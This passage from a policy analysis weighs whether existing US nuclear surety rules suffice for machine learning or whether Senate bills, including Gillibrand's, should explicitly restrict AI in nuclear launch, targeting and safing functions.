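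**Existing surety rules are enough.** The Department of Defense's documents only imply this position, by omission. The 2024 instruction and the Air Force manual regulate software by its possible effects, whatever technology it uses. The best argument for leaving the rules unchanged is that they already forbid any software to start prearming, launch or release without a person, so a ban on AI would add nothing at that point. Rules based on effects also don't need a definition of AI. Both Senate bills borrow a federal definition covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A lawyer could argue that some ordinary guidance computers fit it.

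The strongest reply is that the Air Force criteria are clear about what a component may do, but their methods for checking it are designed for code that a reviewer can read, and a trained network can't be read that way. The criteria also don't bind the Navy, and an Air Force program manager can ask for a deviation. A statute could set a minimum standard for every service.

**Machine learning needs an explicit rule.** Gillibrand's bill is the most detailed version of this position. Before the department deployed a "high-consequence" AI application, an official at the level of Under Secretary or Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or higher, would have to approve it in writing. The department would first have to:

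- test the application under realistic conditions, including hostile ones where feasible;
- document its known limitations, assumptions and ways of failing;
- give trained operators clear procedures for overriding or stopping it;
- keep monitoring it after deployment.

The department would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deploys each category of application. These duties would fill some of the gaps in the Air Force manual.

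The bill applies them rather oddly to nuclear weapons, however. It automatically designates AI for nuclear target selection, launch and detonation as high-consequence, then bans those uses in a later section. The automatic list does not name early warning or nuclear communications, where AI would remain legal. The bill's definition gives nuclear command and control as an example, but the Secretary of Defense would apparently have to designate most such uses.

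The best objection to an explicit rule is that a general law on military AI could be weaker than the nuclear criteria. The committee's bill, for example, sets a policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, makes each approval valid for three years and extends it to any "substantially similar variant." The Air Force, however, certifies an exact version of nuclear critical software. The bill also calls for tests that algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." This is useful for a drone that encounters a new kind of jamming, but a reprogrammed nuclear component would need another independent review before anyone could use it.

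This is a stronger reason to write the rule into the nuclear manuals than to have no rule. The Air Force Safety Center could use the rewrite of its software manual to specify the evidence required for a trained model, without waiting for Congress. That would not help the Navy or protect the president's decision, so it would complement a statutory ban on AI launch decisions, not replace it.

**A blanket ban would block useful applications.** Section 1638 supports this concern. According to Mondaq's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA*, Congress saw opportunities for AI to strengthen strategic communications, reduce the risk of collateral damage and improve models of how weapons work. Encode similarly accepts AI in early warning and communications as long as people keep the critical decisions. The safety case is strongest for models that can only prevent something,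 such as one that spots an intruder or blocks a bomb's release outside an authorized area. Such models could make an accident or theft less likely but could not start a launch.

But both Senate proposals leave room for some uses of AI. The committee's bill bars AI only from the decision to launch or detonate. Gillibrand's exempts AI for defensive cybersecurity, including protecting weapon systems, and for warning of specific threats to military installations. It has no exemption for a model that can only stop a release or launch. Someone could read "execution" to include such a model because it is part of the launch process. A short clause allowing AI that can only withhold a command or make a weapon safe would remove most of that problem, provided the model still passed nuclear certification.

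The use of AI in targeting is harder to settle through the wording of a law. Supporters can argue that a model might find errors in coordinates or reduce civilian deaths, which is one of the benefits Congress listed. Under Gillibrand's bill, a model that only checked a target chosen by people might be legal, but one that proposed the target would not. This difference matters less if planners accept nearly every proposed target, or if they routinely switch to an alternative that the checking model rates higher when it flags a problem.
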